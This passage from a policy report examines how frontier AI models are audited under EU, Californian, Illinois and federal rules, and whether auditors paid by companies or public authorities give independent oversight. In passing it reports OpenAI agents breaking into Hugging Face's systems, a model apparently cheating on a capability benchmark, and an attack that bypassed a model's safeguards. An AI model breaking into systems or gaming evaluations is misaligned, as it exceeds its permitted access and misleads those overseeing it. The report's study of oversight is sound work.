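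Under that chapter, a company has independent outside evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

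The exception for a failed search seems reasonable, because there may be no evaluator available to hire. But a search could also fail because the company offered poor terms to the few organisations that can do this work. Somebody would then have to judge whether the cause was a shortage of evaluators or the company's offer.

The Code's terms on access rely on the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines loosely, as roughly whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the serious risks that the Code covers. Charnock and colleagues' three access levels are one attempt at a more exact standard. Vagueness has some advantages, because an evaluator estimating a fairness gap needs different access from one checking for faked answers, and a fixed list would give some evaluators too much and others too little. But when a company offers black-box access and the evaluator wants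 to fine-tune the model, both can claim that their version is appropriate, and the company can hold to its own because it controls the model.

Companies also set part of the standard themselves. Signatories write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and specifies which are acceptable. An outside evaluator may report how much a model helps with a pathogen, but the company's framework determines whether that is too much. The Commission can object, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models and to evaluate a model itself.

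### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on frontier models. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both laws use the same basic template, which Illinois has since adopted.

Under the template, a large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. In SB 53's version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the developer must write, implement, comply with and publish the framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This turns a voluntary promise into something like a legal obligation, although the company still chooses most of what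 it promises.

Neither California's law nor New York's requires an audit. California does require a large developer to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A company that used no evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both laws as relying on documents that developers produce themselves.

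The California legislature had also softened SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not have to be reported under SB 53, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

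In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which mainly concern auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered ones from conducting covered audits.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to follow one of the standards does not create liability on its own. GovBuddy's summary still describes an earlier version, with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the designated organisations as "effectively super-auditors" that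 could judge whether a system went beyond the minimum legal requirements.

SB 813 may still encourage audits indirectly. If somebody sues a company over harm caused by its AI, an audit of the company under one of the identified standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A company's lawyers might therefore consider an audit worth paying for.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

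Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act's audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each such company has to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. A company that meets the definition later gets 90 days to comply.

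**The company's duty is clear, but the company sets most of the standard itself.** Its framework has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its responses to them, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. An auditor can object if the framework leaves out a subject, but the Act does not set any of the thresholds. For technical standards, too, the framework only has to describe how the company approaches incorporating them.

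The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few of these exist yet for frontier AI. They govern how an auditor works, such as how she selects samples and documents evidence, so she cannot use them to judge whether a company has set its thresholds in the right place.

The auditor's right of access is stronger than in any of the other American laws described here. The auditor receives all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. Courts have used similar supervised inspection in copyright cases.

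It is less clear whether "materials" include a chance to test the model. The auditor is entitled to what it needs to decide whether the company complied. If the framework promises that the company will fine-tune each model before testing it, the auditor has a good argument for seeing those results, and perhaps for repeating part of the work. If the framework never mentions fine-tuning, the company can reply that the auditor does not need to see or do any fine-tuning. A company with a framework that makes few commitments may therefore have to show its auditor less.

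The auditor's report covers whether the company "substantially complied", any material deviations, the state of its internal controls, and the methods and information the auditor used. Within 30 days, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may redact trade secrets and security information, but has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

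DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Act exempts unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to have some. But if a company refused to hand one over, the state would have to find the authority to demand it elsewhere.

A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a Level 2 audit to cost. The fine alone would not make a rich company comply, though bad publicity might. The Act does not require a favourable report before a company releases a model.

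### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary. It is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

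The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to appoint a board committee to receive the reports.

The White House's AI accord calls for an outsider to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so a monitor designed to catch only attempts to copy the weights meets this standard if it catches them, even if it misses many other kinds of misbehaviour.

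The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Avani Desai considers this a large gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's short text supports her claim.

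The accord may still have some effect. Six competitors have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safeguards, which makes it harder for any of them to argue later that such checks are impossible. OpenAI has already tied its November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord.

### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law can displace state law, and the White House wants it to do so for AI. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that aimed to assess and potentially limit the effect of state AI laws, according to the *Statement on the White House Executive Order* (2025) from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. A 2026 White House policy framework proposes that federal law pre-empt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. The framework had not become law as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework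 for AI 2026* (2026).

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law overriding it, or a court would have to find that the state had exceeded its powers. The state laws therefore still stood in late 2026, but a company preparing for an Illinois audit in 2028 cannot be sure the requirement will survive until then.

Congress could also introduce its own audits. DLA Piper says independent audits are under consideration in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from one legislator of each party. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill. Neither gives an auditor any criteria or rights unless it becomes law.

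Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of state law, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The accord is unlikely to qualify, because it is not a law and nobody can enforce it. If Congress overrode state law altogether, this condition would no longer apply.

| Rules | Duty to be audited | Standard | Auditor's access | Status in December 2026 |
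|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly self-assessment | Detailed in law; technical standards late | Strong for notified bodies examining biometric systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | The company's framework, within the Code's structure | "Appropriate" | Applies to companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | The company's framework | None | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
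| California's SB 813 | None | Criteria for auditors, due by January 2028 | None | Enacted |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly | The company's framework, covering ten subjects | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| White House Accord | A promise | Controls work "as intended" | Not specified | Signed; voluntary |

### Auditing a company against its own policy

The company's own policy appears in most rows of this table, so it matters what an auditor can do with one. Suppose the policy of an imaginary Company A contains three rules:

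1. Before each release, staff test the model on 300 questions about dangerous pathogens.
2. If it answers more than 80% correctly, the company adds a special filter before release.
3. The head of safety reviews the result and signs the release form.

The company tests a new model, which scores 76%, and releases it without the filter. An auditor arrives the following spring.

The auditor first checks which version of the policy applied on the day of release, since the company may have changed it. She gets the test records and confirms that they refer to the model that customers received. She marks a sample of 50 answers herself to see whether the company scored them fairly. Then she compares the date on the release form with the launch date, and asks the head of safety what he looked at before signing. Everything is in order, and she reports that the company complied.

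Her conclusion is correct, but the public learns little from it about the danger. The policy gives no reason for the 80% limit. It does not require fine-tuning, and a version fine-tuned on biology might have scored 92%. The 300 questions may measure textbook knowledge better than the skills a weapon-maker needs. None of this is a deviation from the policy, because the company never promised anything else.

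Company B has an identical model and a stricter policy. Its limit is 60%, so the score of 76% requires it to add the filter, and it does. It also promised to repeat the test every month after release but forgot in August. If the auditor considers the omission material, her report has to list it, and Illinois could impose a penalty. Company B would then get the worse report even though its product is safer.

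This gives companies a reason to promise less, and a careful lawyer would advise Company B to replace "every month" with "regularly". The auditor's recommendations might not help much either, because under the Illinois Act they concern how the company can better comply with the requirements. An auditor who thinks the 80% limit is reckless therefore has no obvious place in the report to say so.

Several things discourage companies from competing to set weaker limits. Each company's policy is public, so researchers, journalists and customers can compare Company A's limit with Company B's. In Illinois, a company that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, though it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in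 good faith.

Checking whether a company keeps its promises is also useful in itself. Outsiders can read a policy and criticise it if it is weak, but they need somebody with access to the company's records to find out whether the company follows it. Such an audit is most useful when readers look at the policy along with the report, since seeing only the words "independently audited" is what misleads them most.

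Criteria can also come from outside both the company and the law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US agency NIST as the only generally recognised one. The framework is voluntary and offers guidance on managing risk, not a standard that a model passes or fails. Desai points to a private scheme that combines SOC 2, the established examination of a company's data controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1. It involves technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Businesses could require such a certificate in their contracts long before any legislature required one.

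### New York City's experience with hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a legislature requires audits but gives auditors little to check against. The law applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for a job or promotion, if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. Since July 2023, the city has required these employers to have an independent auditor examine the software for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

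The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group. She divides the number of candidates the tool selected from the group by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 25%, and the ratio for women is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.625 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might sue under other laws. The audit also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees or disadvantages people because of age or disability.

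In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study does not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it but decided that it did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply, a judgement the law leaves largely to the employer. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt from it.

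An audit published by the New York State Comptroller's office in December 2025 suggested that the city was missing violations. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, a weak method here because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such software never reached the right department.

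The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect because thousands of employers may fall under Local Law 144, while only a handful of companies will meet the Illinois thresholds. These companies are well known and must send their reports to the state, so a missing report will be hard to overlook. The thresholds for revenue and computing power also make it harder for a company to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

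The missing pass mark carries over more directly to Illinois. An auditor in New York City calculates a ratio, and an auditor in Illinois will compare a company with its own policy, but neither has to decide whether the ratio is acceptable or the policy adequate. New York City at least prescribes the calculation, so readers can compare two employers. Illinois audits of two companies may have very little in common, because each will follow that company's own framework.

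### Should the law wait for better tests?

Some people conclude that legislators should write a proper standard as soon as possible. Others reply that nobody knows enough to write one.

The first argument for waiting to write tests into law is that they go out of date quickly. If a legislature had required a certain score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, it would have learned in February 2026 that many of the test's problems were faulty. A limit based on METR's time horizons could have rewarded GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating. A legislature may need years to replace a bad test, which a company can do in an afternoon. Meanwhile, companies would train their models to pass the official test, and auditors would spend their time on it instead of looking for new dangers.

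A premature standard can also give customers false comfort and favour large companies. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive assurance process. The largest companies also have the most staff to send to standards-writing meetings. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These engineers understand the technology, but they also bring their employers' interests.

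The argument against waiting is that companies keep writing their own rules in the meantime. Under the White House Accord, the signatories will meet to set standards. Habits formed in those meetings may be hard to change later, because a company that has built its procedures around one method will resist another. And if a serious accident happens during the wait, the harm can't be undone. The wait can be long. When the EU's technical standards were late, companies got 16 more months before the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply.

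Auditors also learn from doing audits. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and its colleagues discovered that they needed a way to check whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. A committee might not have anticipated that. If nobody has to be audited until the standard is ready, the people writing it will have few audits to learn from.

Both sides are partly right because they tend to have different parts of a standard in mind. The warning about obsolete tests is convincing for a particular benchmark or numerical limit, but much weaker as an argument against rules on what an auditor may see, how long a company must keep records, or what a report must disclose. A rule that every safety test must state the model version, the computing budget and whether the model was fine-tuned would have been useful in 2024 and will probably still be useful in 2030.

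A law can therefore establish the duty to be audited, the auditors' access and the form of the report early, and let a public body set the tests and limits and revise them often. SB 813 requires the state agency to review its criteria regularly, though these mainly concern the auditors. Illinois has established the duty and some of the access, but it has not assigned anyone to write limits for the models. Its emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report, and the first is due by January 2029, a year after the audit requirement takes effect. Unless the state or Congress acts before then, the first auditors in Illinois will have to use the limits companies have set for themselves.

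## Who would certify: auditors paid by the companies, or a public authority?

The Illinois Act also lets each company hire its own auditor. Listed companies choose their accountants in much the same way, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their coffee makers. But aircraft makers need a certificate from a government agency. Frontier AI could follow either example. The choice affects how freely examiners can report bad news and whether they can insist on seeing evidence. Both approaches rely on the same small group of people who know how to examine these models.

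### What Enron paid its auditor

Enron, the American energy company, used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved those accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

An Andersen partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have risked losing the whole $52 million in fees, more than twice the audit fee alone. The consulting also meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, so a harsh audit would have criticised Andersen as well as Enron. These pressures could affect the result without anyone taking a bribe, because a partner with a large client to keep can sincerely come to believe that a doubtful figure is acceptable.

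Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, stopped auditing listed companies the following year. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the power to hire and dismiss the auditor from the managers who prepare the accounts to a committee of independent directors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors, gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so it does not have to please the audit firms it inspects.

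The reform reduced auditors' conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the audited company still pays for its audit. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors still depended on their clients after the reform, and that the PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for carelessness and box-ticking.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic had to choose a payment arrangement for embedded evaluators when it began bringing them in in September 2026. The first evaluator it named was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had earlier agreed to buy, will lead the work. This includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing alignment.

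Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will bring to the tests its experience of helping businesses and governments use AI in many industries. Anthropic also argued that the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better way of funding it. It will therefore pay Accenture directly for now, although it believes the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture will also work for other AI developers, and Anthropic will also use other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

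Faculty had more than 400 staff when Accenture announced it would buy the company, and had already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AISI, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Few other candidates could offer as many people or as much money.

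The difficulty is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group, and Anthropic described plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to work with Claude. The companies also sell a joint product that puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the centre of a customer's software development.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this partnership with the evaluators' open letter of 18 September. The letter set three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant business with them, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to meet the first condition but clearly does not meet the second, and Anthropic's announcement gives no reason to suspect a breach of the third.

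Suppose Faculty's team discovers that Claude often ignores instructions when it works in accounting software. Another part of Accenture may be trying to sell Claude to a bank at the same time. A frank report could lose Accenture the sale and damage its relationship with Anthropic. Accenture could forbid its sales staff to contact the evaluators, but the same chief executive would still be responsible for both groups.

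This differs from Andersen's position because much of the money at stake comes from Accenture's customers rather than the audited company. The difference offers little reassurance, because those customers are among the people who most need an honest report. Faculty's earlier work for Anthropic might also be a problem if Faculty helped design safeguards that it will now test, but it is less of a concern if Faculty only tested earlier models. Desai argues that assessors should disclose such relationships before they start work.

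Anthropic has since published its conditions for evaluators of frontier models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators need expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company. Accenture does not seem to meet the last condition, because Anthropic pays it and sells products with it. Stanciuc (2026) also points out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic did disclose the payment and admit that it was not a good long-term arrangement.

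### METR refuses the companies' money

METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its donation page also rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its policy used to be less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

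METR still accepts free access to models and free tokens, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. Companies can withdraw both, which gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with them. But if METR refused them, it would have to pay the companies it audits to test their models, which would probably not make it more independent. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

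Auditors funded by donations also face questions about their independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has criticised METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September, the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them.

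Even if the allegation were true, the conflict would be weaker than Andersen's, because a donor, unlike a client, cannot move the next contract to a friendlier auditor. It could still matter, because a foundation with a large stake in an AI company has more to give away when the company does well, and people who made their fortunes in technology are an obvious source of money for AI safety. If an evaluator discloses its main donors, readers can at least judge the conflict for themselves.

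Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at AVERI, would allow auditors to take fees from AI companies under certain conditions:

- The fee must not depend on the findings.
- The lead auditor may not hold shares in the company, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs.
- The firm has to keep auditing separate from consulting.
- Staff must wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.
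- No single client should provide a large part of the auditor's income.

The last rule is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. Even an auditor that worked for all six signatories of the White House Accord, and nobody else, would exceed both limits, because six equally large clients would each provide almost 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. Accenture could pass this test easily because of its size, so a limit on fees does not rule out every commercial tie.

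METR's policy is stricter about money, but under either approach the company still selects its evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic chose METR for its highest tier of access and gave six METR staff company laptops and desks. It compares the arrangement to resident examiners, whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

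### The company pays, but somebody else chooses

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. It might pay a fixed fee into a fund, and an independent body would then pick an auditor from an approved list. Writing a damaging report would not reduce an auditor's chance of getting the next job.

The fee does not have to be large. A levy of 0.1% on a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois Act, would raise $500,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a Level 1 audit.

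They also mention payment from funds run by regulators or the industry, from business customers, and from insurers. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, since it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But it cares most about losses its policies cover, and may have little interest in a disaster too large for anyone to insure or in harm to people who could never make a claim. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to work better for the everyday use of AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

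Anthropic proposed pooled or state funding in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of the year but recommended no particular design, because there is little evidence on how well they work. An industry-run fund could also leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit if those companies controlled its board.

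An independent body that assigns auditors would have to understand the work well enough to match auditors to tasks. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It would make little sense to assign auditors at random and have SecureBio examine software that monitors coding agents. If the body lacked the knowledge to match them, it might end up asking the company for advice.

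### Who checks the auditors?

A list of approved auditors needs entry requirements. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity and computer security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. Academics could train as part-time auditors, which would bring in people who do not work for AI companies.

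Few people have every skill an audit needs. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors have more experience with internal controls and evidence. An audit would therefore often need a team from several organisations. Brundage and colleagues want a single lead auditor to be responsible for the whole audit, because otherwise each firm could assume another had checked what it had not.

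California's new register of AI auditors could help customers and officials find out who does this work. But registering auditors is a weaker check than testing their competence, and neither shows whether they did a particular audit well.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could pay higher salaries than a government department, but a government would have to approve its standards. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. To check an audit, it might give a second team the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

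A second team would also expose the company's secrets to more people, so companies would probably resist. Since there are few accepted standards for frontier audits, inspectors would at first have little to enforce beyond basic rules on independence and record-keeping. The AI Evaluator Forum has published such rules in a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

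Auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits. A company whose share price falls after a bad report might sue the auditor, which could be a small non-profit that cannot afford a long court case. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could then refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need it. They suggest a limited safe harbour for auditors who follow accepted practice.

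The same body would also need protection from the industries it deals with. Brundage and colleagues recommend that many of its board members come from outside both AI and auditing, and that several governments have the power to appoint and remove them.

### How many people can do this work?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the main organisations testing frontier models for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AISI was the largest, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

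Funding has become less scarce, at least for METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $17 million. In September 2026, Protos reported that donors had committed a further $71 million in the previous six months. Protos doubles this to $142 million a year, but donors often spread a commitment over several years, so METR may have much less to spend each year.

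The companies have far more money. Anthropic raised funds at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, and it plans to spend $1 billion on embedded evaluation over five years. If it spends the money evenly, this one programme will receive $100 million every six months, which is more than METR's donors committed over a six-month period.

METR's $71 million would pay for 71 Level 2 audits at $1 million each, but there are not enough people to carry them out. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers even with its new funding. She has also described the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as a difficulty.

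If six companies each released a major model every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues cite, there would be about 20 models to audit a year. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, so a team of that size could complete three a year, and examining all 20 models would take about seven teams, or 42 people. That is at least twice Apollo's staff in January, and Apollo is assessing only four claims, none of them about biological weapons or the theft of weights. A wealthy industry could train 42 people, but it would take time.

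Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, proposes a higher standard. He told Krywko that the audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that part of the work.

A shortage of auditors also makes it less useful to have an independent body select them. If only two organisations can examine a model for hidden goals, and one has just advised the company on its training, the body has hardly any choice. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against leaving oversight of AI to a few organisations. Accenture's large team would help ease the shortage, though the firm's independence is in doubt.

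### What can public institutes demand?

A public institute does not need a fee from the company or approval from a donor, but it can insist on an inspection only if the law gives it that power.

| Body | Staff and resources | Power over companies | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 |
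| US CAISI | Far fewer resources than the UK AISI | None; voluntary agreements | Tests before release, mainly for national security risks |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Can appoint outside experts; METR gives it technical help | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines through the Commission | Powers began in August 2026, so there is little record to judge |

The UK AISI has shown that a government can recruit capable evaluators. It found the attack that got past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. But a company that disliked the institute's findings could decline to send it the next model, just as it could with METR.

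CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI is not independent of the industry, noting that it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That description suggests a partner more than an inspector. Hatheway also objects that a focus on national security leaves out concerns such as privacy.

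The Trump administration later prepared a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but told a handful of technology firms at a private meeting that the framework would not be published. Semafor reported fears in the industry that firms outside the meeting would not take part because they knew too little about the reviews. The administration may have security reasons for keeping some tests secret, since published questions about weapons could help people who mean harm, but it could still publish the general criteria. Without them, a customer who hears that a model was reviewed cannot know what the reviewers looked for or what would have counted as a failure.

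The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

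A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Illinois Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

The Commission's power is closer to a bank examiner's than anything a voluntary agreement provides. But the AI Office is still not a certifier, because companies can release a model in Europe without waiting for an evaluation. The Office would also have to choose which models to examine, and it relies partly on outside technical help.

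### Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Aviation shows how a public certifier can come to depend on the company it supervises. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA does not have enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees inspect and approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, for example, the company pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work.

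Over time, the FAA delegated more of the certification work. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The 96% figure does not prove that the FAA was careless, since many parts are simple and well understood, and a shortage of inspectors is a good reason to concentrate on the others. A better test is whether independent people examined the parts whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and whether Boeing's staff felt free to report problems. In internal surveys, 39% of the staff who represented the FAA said they felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to Boeing's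 timetable often overruled technical experts.

In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. It did not abolish delegation; doing so would have required the FAA to find many more specialists.

An AI authority would be under similar pressure. Imagine one with 100 specialists that has to approve 20 major models a year. A company offers to run most of the tests with its own engineers, who know the model and already have access to it. The authority accepts, and its staff check a sample of the results. This works well for several years, so the authority checks a smaller sample. Its staff get less practice, and some of the best leave for better-paid jobs at the companies. Eventually, nobody at the authority can tell whether a difficult test was done properly.

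The authority may have to delegate some of the work, but it could keep the most important judgements for itself. For example, it could let a company test whether its model reports its sources correctly, while the authority's own staff test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The authority would also need to give the company's engineers a confidential way to contact it, since the surveys at Boeing suggest that many would otherwise keep quiet.

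Engineers know a good deal about which parts of an aircraft are critical and how they fail, which helps aviation regulators decide what they can safely delegate. A language model has no equivalent list of parts, so an AI authority would find that decision much harder.

### What a public certifier would and would not fix

| Weakness | Auditor hired by the company | Voluntary public institute | Public authority with legal powers |
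|---|---|---|---|
| The company can choose a lenient examiner | Yes | Partly, by refusing to take part | No |
| The examiner needs the company's fee | Usually | No | No |
| The company can refuse access | Yes, unless a contract or law prevents it | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine |
| Examiners are scarce and companies pay better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examiners may grow too close to staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
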